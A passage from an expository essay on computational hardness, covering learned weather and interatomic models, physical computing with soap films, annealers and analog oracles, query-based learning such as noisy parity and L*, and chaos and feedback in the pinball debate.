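The researchers then tested the learned model Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, and the one-hour version's errors grew more as they would under the butterfly effect. The one-hour version may also lose accuracy because it has to run 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up. But in the Lorenz 96 tests, networks given only the slow variables still mostly lacked the butterfly effect at the shortest time step, so taking many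 steps doesn't produce it by itself.

Learned models can even run backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to infer earlier weather from later weather, and its results were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching forecast network. Running the equations of physics backwards fails quickly because friction and mixing normally smooth out small differences, and reversing them makes those differences grow rapidly. The networks have apparently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, so their slow error growth is not good evidence that the atmosphere is predictable further ahead than meteorologists think.

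A hardness argument can depend heavily on the method it assumes. According to an older estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a method that finds a past state of the atmosphere closely matching the present one and looks at what happened next. Neural networks don't need such a close match because they learn a smooth relation between one state and the next, and 40 years of data were enough for them to make useful forecasts.

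### Weather outside the training data

Forecasts matter most when the weather is unlike anything in the records. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested a learned model called FourCastNet on such weather by removing strong storms from its training data. Low air pressure at a cyclone's centre is a sign of strength, so they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly meant all samples with cyclones of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they trained other networks after removing the same amount at random from the samples without strong cyclones.

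They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, whose pressure falls below 970 hPa in ERA5. The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storms would stop strengthening at around 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They forecast ordinary weather and the cyclones' paths as well as the others did, so neither of these scores would have revealed the problem.

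When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the networks could still forecast some strong cyclones there, apparently by learning from those in other oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls this kind of learning "translocation". Storms outside the tropics often have equally low pressure, but they didn't help, probably because they form in a different way. Translocation may also explain why the learned model GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well.

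In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined heat, cold and wind records set in 2020. They counted a record wherever the weather went beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and month, and found about 249,000. One heatwave can account for many of these because every grid cell counts separately. The learned models mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast across all weather, but the physics-based forecast did better on the records at almost every lead time.

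The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far a new record exceeded the old one, as if their predictions were capped near the old record. With a strict cap at 40°C, for example, a forecast would be 1°C too low on a 41°C day and 5°C too low on a 45°C day. The physics-based model was much less affected.

Testing only on cases where a record occurred can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the cases where each model had forecast a record. The physics-based model still did better. However, they tested only models that produce a single forecast, and training for a single best forecast tends to smooth out extremes. Newer models that produce ensembles avoid some of this smoothing.

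WeatherNext Cyclones shows that learned models can forecast strong cyclones when their training data includes detailed records of many such storms. Alet and colleagues say this is evidence against the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. But Sun and colleagues asked whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, and we can't tell that from the WeatherNext Cyclones results.

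AI forecasts can be less accurate when a storm behaves unusually, even if its strength is familiar. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Learned forces between atoms

Chemists use a different kind of shortcut to simulate molecules and materials. A simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and repeats. The forces come from quantum mechanics, and the computing time needed to calculate them with the usual methods grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms.

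A learned interatomic potential is a model, often a neural network, that estimates a system's energy from the positions of its atoms. The forces follow from how the energy changes when an atom moves. Since the model usually uses only each atom's close neighbours, the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. A system ten times larger takes about ten times as much computation, whereas a method that scales with the cube of the number of atoms would take a thousand times as much.

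The potential greatly reduces the computation needed for each step, but unlike a learned weather model, it doesn't skip any steps. Simulating a billionth of a second still takes about a million of them.

The training data usually come from quantum calculations on selected arrangements of atoms, many of them close to stable ones. The model's errors can be large for arrangements unlike these, such as atoms squeezed close together, breaking chemical bonds, or the surface of a material when the training data covered only its interior. For example, if the model underestimates how strongly two atoms repel each other at short range, the simulation may move them closer together than they could get in reality. The next step starts from an arrangement even less like the training data, where the model's error may be larger still.

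## Using a physical process to compute the answer

Real atoms move without anyone calculating the forces on them, unlike the simulated atoms in the previous section. We might therefore be able to solve hard problems with little computation by building a physical system whose lowest-energy state encodes the answer, letting it settle and reading off the result. People have proposed doing this with soap films, proteins, magnets and quantum devices.

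### Soap films

The Steiner tree problem from the FrontierCO tests is to connect points by the shortest network, with extra junctions allowed. It is NP-hard even when the points lie on a flat surface. People can try to solve it with soap by fixing a peg for each point between two parallel glass plates, dipping the plates into soapy water and taking them out. A film forms between the pegs, and surface tension shrinks its area. Because the plates are a fixed distance apart, a smaller area means a shorter network.

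Suppose four pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 1.2 units wide and 1 unit high. Away from the pegs, films are stable only where three of them meet at angles of 120 degrees. Two networks connect all four pegs in this way:

- A horizontal film in the middle, with two arms at each end, has a total length of 1.2 + √3, or about 2.93.
- A vertical film in the middle, with two arms at each end, has a total length of 1 + 1.2√3, or about 3.08.

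To change from the longer network to the shorter one, the vertical film has to shrink until all four arms meet at a single point, and a horizontal film then has to grow from that point. The shortest network in which the arms meet at one point consists of the rectangle's two diagonals, whose total length is about 3.12, so the film would have to get longer before it could get shorter. Surface tension alone can't lengthen the film, so a film that forms in the longer network stays there unless something disturbs it. The longer network is called a local minimum because every small change makes it longer, even though a shorter network exists.

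The number of possible networks grows rapidly with the number of pegs. Ten pegs can be linked through three-way junctions in about two million ways, and 20 pegs in about 2 × 10²⁰. Most of these networks can't form for a given layout of pegs, but the film may get stuck in any that can, even if a shorter one exists.

Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*, used soap films to argue that P equals NP. They reasoned that a soap film quickly finds the shortest network connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem, and that a computer can simulate the film without much slowdown, so a computer could solve the problem quickly too. They counted the steps needed to build the frame, plus two for dipping it and taking it out, but left out the time the film takes to settle. They also assumed that the film settles into the shortest network.

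In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) tested whether soap film forms the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. He used two glass plates, copper rods as pegs, and a tub of soapy water, with layouts of three to seven pegs from a standard collection of test problems. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but did worse with more. Dipping the same layout again could produce an entirely different network. Sometimes the film failed to connect all the pegs, or formed a triangular bubble that could never be part of a shortest network. Some films slowly improved after forming, and this improvement could take about ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

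These were informal trials, and misplaced pegs or unsteady hands may explain some of the failures. But even perfect results would have proved little, since a computer can easily solve layouts of seven pegs. To support the claim that P equals NP, the films would have to keep succeeding as the number of pegs grows, without taking exponentially longer.

### Proteins that settle in the wrong shape

Proteins can get stuck in local minima too. Prions, which cause several fatal brain diseases, are misfolded proteins that can make other copies of the same protein misfold. Both the normal and misfolded shapes can last a long time, so at least one is probably only a local minimum.

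Aaronson suggests that natural proteins seldom get stuck because evolution favours reliable folding. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (1994) concludes that only a small fraction of all amino acid sequences fold reliably. So if someone designed a protein to encode a hard SAT formula, we would have no particular reason to expect it to fold quickly or into the right shape.

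### The extended Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything we would naturally call computable. The extended version adds that if any device can compute something efficiently, a Turing machine can compute it in polynomial time. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) gives a version for analog computers, which calculate with continuous quantities such as lengths or voltages. This version holds that a digital computer can simulate any finite analog computer in time polynomial in the resources the analog computer uses.

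If that is right and P differs from NP, no analog computer can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem with polynomial resources. Under the same assumptions, Bringsjord and Taylor's argument works in reverse. A computer can simulate soap films efficiently, so the films can't always find the shortest network quickly.

Analog computers can still be useful. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) describes the Differential Analyser, a mechanical computer built at MIT in 1931 to solve differential equations. Engineers used such machines for decades before digital computers replaced them.

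A device can seem fast while using an enormous amount of some resource other than time. For example, 10²⁰ strands of DNA could test 10²⁰ assignments of a SAT formula at once, but this would extend brute-force search by only about 66 variables.

Another proposal is to leave a computer running on Earth and travel at nearly the speed of light, so that much less time passes for the traveller. For a million years to pass on Earth during one year on the spaceship, the ship would need about a million times the energy in its mass. Aaronson points out that an exponential gain in computing time would therefore take an exponential amount of energy.

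### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the most serious challenge to the extended thesis, because they can factor large numbers in polynomial time. If ordinary computers can't do the same, the thesis is false as stated, though it could still hold with a quantum computer in place of the Turing machine.

Most researchers don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all 2ⁿ assignments to a formula with n variables, but measuring it gives only one of them. To be useful, an algorithm must first make the correct assignments much more likely to appear.

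Theorists have proved that a quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) steps to search the assignments of n variables if it can only test whether each assignment works. Lov Grover's algorithm achieves this. At a billion steps per second, searching the assignments of a formula with 100 variables would take about 13 days instead of 40 trillion years. But with 200 variables, even the quantum search would take about 40 trillion years. An algorithm that uses the formula's structure might be faster, and nobody has proved that a polynomial-time one is impossible.

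Aaronson proposes treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. One could then reject a new physical theory partly because it would make these problems easy. He also gives a version for a fixed problem size, which is that no physical procedure can decide in general, within 10⁸⁰ seconds, whether a network of 100 million nodes contains 10 million that are all linked to one another. The principle is still a conjecture, but the failures of soap films and other devices make it more plausible.

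### Annealers and Ising machines

Some companies and laboratories build Ising machines, which are devices, often electronic or optical, that physically search for low-energy states. The problem must first be written as an Ising model, a set of two-state elements called spins, with penalties that depend on the states of individual spins and of pairs. Finding the states with the lowest total penalty, or energy, is NP-hard in general.

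Even two spins can have a local minimum. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each spin that is down, plus 3 if the spins differ. With both down, the total is 2. Flipping either spin alone raises it to 4, but flipping both lowers it to 0. A machine that makes only single flips that reduce the penalty would stay at 2.

A quantum annealer is designed to avoid such traps. It starts with a simple system whose lowest-energy state is easy to prepare, then gradually changes the interactions between the spins until they encode the problem. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the system, it stays in its lowest-energy state, which at the end encodes the answer. The time needed depends mainly on the gap between the lowest energy and the next one up. It grows roughly as one over the square of the smallest gap during the process, so if each added spin halves that gap, the time quadruples with each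 spin.

Early evidence on this method was mixed. Aaronson describes simulations by Edward Farhi and colleagues that suggested polynomial running times on random problems, but the problems had at most about 20 variables. Other researchers constructed SAT formulas on which a standard version of the method takes exponential time. In these formulas, most starting points lead towards an assignment that satisfies nearly all the clauses, and very few towards one that satisfies them all. On some formulas, the quantum method takes polynomial time and simulated annealing takes exponential time, but other conventional algorithms solve those formulas easily.

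These results are from 2005 or earlier, so they don't measure how well today's much larger machines perform. They still show why the choice of competitor matters, because beating simulated annealing is weak evidence of an advantage if another conventional solver is faster.

The time for a single run can also be misleading. If a run takes a thousandth of a second but finds the best state only 1% of the time, it takes about 460 runs to have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. If the success rate falls to 0.1% on larger problems, the number of runs rises to about 4,600. A fair comparison should include the time for all these runs and the time to convert the problem into an Ising model.

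### A computer that consults an experiment

Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa, John Tucker and colleagues have studied the more general question of what a computer could do if it could run physical experiments during a calculation. *An Analogue-Digital Church-Turing Thesis* (Beggs, Costa and colleagues, 2014) combines a Turing machine with an experiment that acts as an oracle, an outside source that answers the machine's questions. The machine sets up the experiment, waits for a limited time, and receives either a result or a message that time has run out.

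One such experiment measures an unknown mass by collisions. Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2010), in *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*, describe how it works:

1. The machine fires a test particle of known mass at the unknown one, which is at rest.
2. If the test particle is lighter than the unknown mass, it bounces back. If it is heavier, it continues forward.
3. The machine waits until the test particle passes a marker one metre away on either side, which shows whether the unknown mass is larger or smaller.
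4. The machine chooses a new test mass halfway between the closest known limits and repeats the process. Each collision gives one more binary digit.

The closer the two masses are, the more slowly the test particle moves after the collision. If it starts at one metre per second, the time in seconds to reach a marker is the sum of the masses divided by their difference. Suppose the unknown mass is 0.7 kg:

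| Difference between the masses | Approximate waiting time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 14 seconds |
| 0.001 kg | 23 minutes |
| 0.000001 kg | 16 days |
| 0.000000001 kg | 44 years |

Each additional decimal digit takes about ten times as long to read, and each additional binary digit about twice as long, so a computer that can wait a million time steps can read only about 20 binary digits.

In *An Analogue-digital Model of Computation*, Ambaram, Beggs and colleagues (2016) find that idealised versions of several other experiments also take exponential time, including weighing on a balance and using a pendulum to locate the equator. Averaging repeated noisy measurements doesn't avoid this, because halving a random error takes four times as many repetitions. Beggs and colleagues conjecture that every reasonable physical measurement takes time at least exponential in the number of digits, but they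 haven't proved it.

### Where the extra power comes from

In theory, this machine can solve problems that no ordinary computer can, because the digits of the unknown mass, like the advice described earlier, could record which computer programs eventually stop.

The extra power comes entirely from the information in the mass. Someone would already have to know the answers to make such a mass deliberately, and anyone who found one by chance could not recognise it. The mass would also have to be exact to infinitely many digits. A kilogram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, so adding or removing single atoms can set its mass to only about 25 decimal digits.

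Beggs and colleagues reply that Turing machines are idealised too, since they have unlimited memory. That is fair if the aim is to compare mathematical models. But a real computer with limited memory can still do much of what a Turing machine does, whereas a real mass won't contain the answers to an undecidable problem unless someone puts them there.

One of their theorems shows where the power comes from. They set the unknown mass in a balance experiment to exactly one half, allowed perfectly precise test masses, and required the machine to be able to count its own waiting times. The combined machine could then solve exactly the problems in P in polynomial time, so the experiment added no computational power.

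If the waiting times could instead follow an arbitrary timetable, the machine could solve everything in P/poly, the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve with polynomial-length advice. The extra information would then come from the timetable instead of the mass. For a question of length k, the timetable can encode a bit by allowing either 2k or 2k + 1 steps. The machine chooses a test mass that makes the balance respond between those two times, so whether it gets an answer reveals the bit.

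### What BPP//log⋆ means

Beggs and colleagues propose that any combination of a computer and an experiment can solve, in polynomial time, only problems in a class called BPP//log⋆. This class contains the problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with advice whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input size. The star means that advice for long inputs must also work for shorter ones. The advice corresponds to the digits that the machine has time to read.

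Advice this short cannot make NP-complete problems easy unless they were already easy. Suppose a fast algorithm could solve SAT formulas of size 1,000 with 30 bits of advice. There are only about a billion possible 30-bit strings, or 1,000³, so we could use each one to look for a satisfying assignment and check any assignment we found. In general, the number of possible strings is polynomial in the input size, so this would give a fast randomised algorithm for SAT that needs no advice and no experiment.

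The BPP//log⋆ limit is a conjecture for experiments in general. Beggs and colleagues prove it for certain kinds of measurement under extra assumptions, including that the allowed waiting time grows exponentially with the number of digits. Without that assumption, the upper limit they prove for some experiments is the larger class P/poly. For an experiment that fires particles at a rounded wedge, Ambaram and colleagues prove a limit with slightly longer advice, up to the square of the logarithm. They get the BPP//log⋆ limit when the machine also has access to exact physical time.

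In *Physical Computation, P/poly and P/log⋆*, Whyman (2016) considers the proposal well justified but notes that it doesn't formally define the devices it covers. He defines a class of error-free classical systems that reach P/poly when every operation takes a fixed time. Under more realistic limits on the speed of measurements and changes, their power can fall to P/log⋆, the version of the class without randomness.

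### Learning how one material behaves

In all these proposals, someone starts with an arbitrary problem and tries to make a physical system solve it. But experimenters usually want to know how a particular material behaves, for example whether an alloy cracks when it cools.

A soap film that gets stuck at a length of 3.08 gives the wrong answer if we want the shortest network connecting the four pegs, but the right answer if we want to know what the film will do when we lift it out of the water. Similarly, window glass is not in the lowest-energy arrangement of its atoms, but an engineer choosing a window only needs to know how the glass behaves.

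Computational hardness limits physical processes used to solve arbitrary encoded problems, because they have to reach the correct answer for every instance, including those on which they get stuck or take exponentially long to settle. Measuring a particular material avoids this limit because the material's actual behaviour is the answer, whether or not the material has reached its lowest-energy state. The measurement can be quick even when calculating that behaviour from the positions of the atoms would be impractical.

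A physical measurement applies only to the material tested, under the conditions of the test. An experiment on one alloy doesn't show how a different alloy will behave unless the two are similar enough for the result to carry over. If someone designs a magnet to encode a SAT formula, measuring it shows what state the magnet reached, but that state may not satisfy the formula. Measurements can also be slow, noisy or expensive, so experimenters still have to decide which ones are worth making.

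## Choosing experiments and changing the environment

A well-chosen experiment can replace a large amount of computation. Noisy parity, the problem of solving parity equations when some of them contain errors, is a clear example. It seems hard for a solver that can only observe the equations it is given, but it is easy for one that can choose which equations to ask about.

### Finding a secret from unreliable answers

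Suppose someone has a secret string of 100 bits. Each example has an input, also a string of 100 bits, and a label. The correct label is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in the positions where the secret has a one, and 0 otherwise. But a random 10% of the labels are wrong.

If every label were right, a little over 100 random examples would usually be enough to find the secret by elimination. Elimination adds examples together, which also combines their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ. With 10% errors, a sum of two labels is right 82% of the time, but a sum of 50 is right only about 50.0007% of the time.

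Their own algorithm adds fewer examples together. It looks for pairs that agree on a block of bits, adds them to turn that block into zeros, and repeats this with the next block. For a secret of n bits, the time and the number of examples still grow as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, only slightly better than exponential. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists a polynomial-time method as an open question.

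An ordinary computer can recover a 100-bit secret. About one in 38,000 random sets of 100 examples has no errors, so the computer can run elimination on one set after another and check each result against fresh examples. With 1,000 bits, this would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries.

Now suppose the learner can choose the inputs. It can pick any input, flip one bit and compare the two labels. If both labels are right, the labels differ exactly when the secret has a 1 in that position. For example, if the secret is 101, the input 110 has the label 1. Flipping the last bit gives 111, whose label is 0, so the last bit of the secret is 1. Flipping the middle bit instead gives 100, whose label is still 1, so the middle bit of the secret is 0.

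If 10% of the labels are wrong, a comparison is right when both of its labels are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The learner can make 41 comparisons for each bit and take the majority result. For a 100-bit secret, this takes 8,200 queries and recovers every bit with a probability above 99.9%. A 1,000-bit secret needs ten times as many queries.

The method relies on the errors being independent. Repeating a question doesn't help if the same wrong answer comes back every time. But Feldman (2007), in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions*, points out that a learner who never asks about the same input twice can treat even these persistent errors as independent, so the learner should start each comparison from a new random input. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a faulty instrument reverses the label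 whenever the seventh bit of the input is 1, the learner will get the seventh bit of the secret wrong however many comparisons it makes.

*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (Peng, 2026) shows the same gap between learning from random samples and learning with queries. The learner tries to describe a hidden set of bit strings with a regular structure, such as all the solutions of some parity equations. It sees random members of a corrupted version of the set, with some strings missing and some false ones added. A modest number of samples contains enough information to describe the hidden set roughly, but if noisy parity is hard, no polynomial-time method can extract that description from them. If the learner can also ask whether a particular string belongs to the corrupted set, a polynomial-time method exists, as long as the parameters that describe the structure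 stay fixed. But at one level of corruption, finding the hidden set exactly can take exponentially many queries when its size is unknown, even though a rough description is easy to find.

### Learning how a sealed box works

Many systems have memory, so their response depends on what has happened to them before. A finite automaton is a simple model of such a system. It has a fixed number of internal states, and each input symbol moves it from one state to another.

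Suppose a sealed box has a lamp and two buttons, a and b. Button a does nothing. Button b moves the box through a cycle of four states, and the lamp is on only in the fourth, so it lights after the third press of b, the seventh, the eleventh and so on. We can reset the box, press any sequence of buttons and look at the lamp, but we can't see the box's state.

Dana Angluin found an efficient way to work out such a box, which she called L\*. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, gave the learner two kinds of question. It can ask what the lamp does after a given sequence, and it can propose a complete description of the box. If the description is wrong, a teacher replies with a sequence for which it gives the wrong answer. Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, works through this example with a later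 refinement of the algorithm:

1. The lamp is off at the start and stays off after one press of either button. The learner proposes a box with a single state whose lamp never lights.
2. The teacher replies that bbb lights the lamp. The learner checks where its description first goes wrong. It finds that pressing bb lights the lamp if b has already been pressed, but not from the start. These must therefore be two different states, and "press bb and look" becomes a test for telling states apart.
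3. So far, the state after bb looks the same as the start. The learner proposes a box with two states, whose lamp still never lights, and the teacher gives bbb again. This time the learner finds that one more b lights the lamp after bb but not from the start, so bb leads to a third state.
4. After bbb the lamp is on, so this is a fourth state. After bbbb, every test gives the same result as at the start. The learner proposes a cycle of four states, which is correct.

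For a box with m states and k buttons, and counterexamples at most n presses long, the learner needs at most about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n lamp tests and m proposals. With 100 states, two buttons and counterexamples of up to 1,000 presses, the limit is about 31,000 tests.

Someone who can only watch other people press the buttons may face a much harder task. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved that a polynomial-time method for learning automata from random examples could be used to break RSA encryption, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. Anyone can encrypt their own messages with a public key, and each encrypted message, paired with the original, is a labelled example of how to decrypt. If a learner could generalise from such examples, an eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages.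 Kearns and Valiant showed that even finite automata can represent functions that are hard to learn for this reason.

This is a worst-case result, and many automata people meet in practice may still be easy to learn by watching. L\* also has two advantages over a passive learner, because it chooses its tests and receives counterexamples.

### When asking questions doesn't help

L\* relies heavily on the counterexamples if the box is a combination lock, whose lamp lights only after one particular sequence of 50 presses. The box needs only 52 states, but there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and a failed attempt rules out almost nothing except itself. L\* would finish quickly only because the teacher's first counterexample would be the combination. A laboratory usually has no such teacher, and researchers who tried random sequences instead would almost certainly never find the right one.

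Some systems are designed so that choosing which inputs to test doesn't help a learner. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, proves that if certain cryptographic problems are hard, several kinds of rule stay hard to learn even when the learner can ask about any input. These include logical formulas and combinations of several finite automata. The proof uses an encryption scheme that keeps a message secret even from an attacker who can have other messages correctly decrypted on request.

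The number of experiments needed to find the best protein sequence depends on whether each amino acid's effect depends on the others. A protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. A laboratory that tested a trillion every day would need about 10¹¹⁸ days to test them all. But suppose we want the most stable version of a known protein, and each position contributes to stability independently of the others. Then testing the 1,900 ways to change a single amino acid would show the best choice at every position, and therefore the best of all 10¹³⁰ sequences.

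Positions in a real protein interact, so the best single changes may not work well together. Testing all of the roughly 1.8 million ways to change two amino acids at once would reveal interactions between pairs of positions but not among three or more. The number of experiments needed therefore depends much more on how the positions interact than on the number of possible sequences.

When only a few factors matter, experiments can find them quickly. Suppose two versions of a recipe differ in all 1,000 settings, and only one version works. We can make a third version that takes half its settings from each. If it works, we compare it with the version that failed, and if it fails, with the one that worked. Either way, only 500 differences remain. Repeating this about ten times finds a setting that matters. Feldman describes this kind of binary search as the basis of several learning algorithms.

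A learner also can't always choose its inputs. To find out what happens at the far end of a building, a robot has to get there first, and it may not know the way. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) shows, under an assumption about noisy parity, that learning by acting can be computationally harder than learning to predict from examples. Acting is most useful when the learner can easily reach informative situations.

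### Closed-loop laboratories

In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The software often fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of each untested recipe and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks recipes with good predicted results or high uncertainty.

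Suppose a furnace has 1,000 temperature settings, and an alloy's strength rises to a single peak as the temperature goes up and then falls. If we test two settings and the hotter one gives a stronger alloy, the peak can't be below the cooler one, so we can discard all the settings below it without testing each one. With accurate measurements, repeating such comparisons finds the best setting in at most 15 experiments. Trying the settings in random order would take about 500 on average.

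The size of this advantage depends on the target. If any setting in the best 5% is good enough, 45 random experiments have a 90% chance of finding one. A claim that software found a good material many times faster than random choice therefore means little unless we know how good the material had to be. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A metallurgist who expects a single peak would narrow the range in much the same way, so a fair test would compare the software with a metallurgist who has the same equipment and number of experiments.

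The search method may carry over to a new material even if its result does not. If one alloy's best temperature is 640°C, another's may be quite different, but 15 more experiments would find it, provided that the new alloy also has a single peak. If it has two peaks, the search may discard the range that contains the higher one. A laboratory can reduce this risk by using some experiments to test settings that its model predicts will do poorly, though the search then takes longer when the model is right.

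### Pinball and the limits of prediction

So far, the aim has been to learn about something. But people often want a particular outcome, and they may be able to get it without predicting much. The difference between these two aims is central to a debate about pinball.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, argues that chaos limits how well any player can do, however intelligent. He considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. Suppose the ball's path is slightly off:

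1. Because the disk is curved, an error of size e changes the angle of the surface where the ball hits by at least e/R, where R is the disk's radius.
2. The bounce doubles the error in angle, to 2e/R.
3. The ball then travels at least the distance L to the next disk, so its path is off by at least 2Le/R when it arrives.

With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the width of an atom exceeds 2 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. As in weather forecasting, greater precision helps only a little, since aiming a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only about nine bounces.

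The calculation is sound, but Heninger also concludes that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan to do consistently well. Gwern objects in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* that this doesn't follow. Heninger himself describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back to the flippers. They mostly keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Another commenter quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

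Heninger's limit holds for the game he analyses, in which the player launches the ball and can't touch it again. In the real game, the player can hit the ball again, so they have to predict only the next shot. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the same argument would apply equally to humans, yet some people are much better at pinball than others.

### How feedback keeps errors small

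Feedback means measuring what a system is doing and using the result to correct it. Suppose errors in a machine's position double every second, and we can measure the position to within 1 mm. If we measure once and then leave the machine alone, the error can grow to about a metre in ten seconds. If we measure and correct it every second, the error never exceeds about 2 mm, however long the machine runs.

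This works only if the correction comes quickly. If it arrives five seconds after the measurement, the 1 mm error has grown to 32 mm. To keep the error to 2 mm with that delay, we would have to measure 16 times more precisely. The correction also has to be strong enough to overcome the error. Gwern describes speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention as substitutes. He gives the example of fusion reactors, where the plasma is very chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but is held in place by control systems that are fast but aren't especially sophisticated.

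Some unstable systems can be kept stable without measuring them. An upside-down pendulum normally falls, but it can stay upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

John von Neumann hoped that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones, according to a paraphrase by Freeman Dyson that Gwern quotes. Gwern argues that instability makes control easier, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect. But we need to know which push will have the effect we want. If a small disturbance could prevent a hurricane three weeks from now, finding it would require a forecast accurate enough to distinguish its effects from those of countless other disturbances. Frequent corrections remove the need for such a long-range forecast in a pinball machine or a reactor, where people can act on the whole system, but nobody can act on the whole atmosphere.

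Many hard problems don't involve a process that can be steered. In an online exchange with Gwern, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, gives the example of working out who would win from a random Go position. The answer is hard to compute, but not because the position is unstable. Gwern replies that such positions don't arise naturally. That is true of random positions, but people sometimes need the exact answer to a hard question.

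### Simpler surroundings and simpler designs

People can also change the surroundings so that an easy method is good enough. Suppose the warehouse robot from the first section estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled. After 100 metres it may be off by a metre, enough to hit a shelf. If the floor has a barcode every two metres, the robot can correct its estimate at each one, and the drift never exceeds 2 cm. This requires no better understanding of wheels or floors. But the robot then depends on the barcodes, so it may get lost in an unmarked building or when a pallet covers several of them.

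Designers have even more freedom, since they can choose what to build. For example, programmers can often avoid the halting problem by writing programs that are guaranteed to stop. A program must eventually stop if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and the program has no other way to repeat itself. Some useful programs don't fit this rule, such as one that searches for a proof of unknown length. Designers can avoid the hard problem this way only if at least one predictable design does the job.

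Chemists and engineers make similar choices when they pick a well-understood material over one that might be slightly better. They need to predict only how that material behaves, and they can choose it partly because they know how to do so. As with proteins chosen because they fold predictably, worst-case hardness matters less here than when the instance comes from a customer, an opponent or nature.

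### What it costs to act

The 8,200 queries for the noisy secret take a little over two hours at one per second, but 22 years at one per day. The learner can choose them all in advance, however, and run them at the same time. Feldman notes that this is valuable in biology, where tests are slow but laboratories can do many at once. L\* usually can't work this way because its later questions depend on earlier answers, so extra equipment helps it less.

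Many experiments also can't be undone. The learner with the sealed box has to reset it before each test, and the pairwise comparisons need two trials that differ in only one respect. A doctor can't give a patient one drug, return the patient to the same condition and then try another. Medical researchers compare groups of patients instead, which takes many more people because patients differ in other ways. A government studying the effect of a tax has even fewer comparable cases.

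The most informative experiment may be too dangerous to carry out. Bursting a boiler is the surest way to find its pressure limit, which is reasonable with a test boiler but not with one that heats a hospital. Engineers can keep to pressures they believe are safe, but then they have to extrapolate to higher ones. Relying on feedback to control a system can also be dangerous. If feedback is all that keeps a reactor or an aircraft stable, a failed sensor can cause an accident within seconds, so the designers need backups and a safe way to shut the system down.

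Other people may also respond to what the learner does. If the owner of the 100-bit secret replaces it after every 1,000 queries, a learner that needs 8,200 queries can never finish. Banks can similarly stop someone from guessing a password by blocking the account after a few wrong attempts. In the pinball discussion, Gwern lists ways to get a high score without playing well, such as moving the ball with magnets or opening the back of the machine. None requires predicting how the ball will bounce, but the machine's owner can add a lock, watch the players or throw them out. Similarly, lazygraduatestudent points out that an attacker who can't break an encryption scheme may need physical access to one of the devices, and the people using them can try to prevent that.

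## Whether computational hardness limits how capable AI can become

The methods described so far get around hardness one problem at a time, and each sometimes fails. Some writers conclude that hardness will prevent AI from ever becoming much more capable than people. Others claim to have proved that no machine can efficiently learn human-like intelligence from data.

### The argument from rising difficulty

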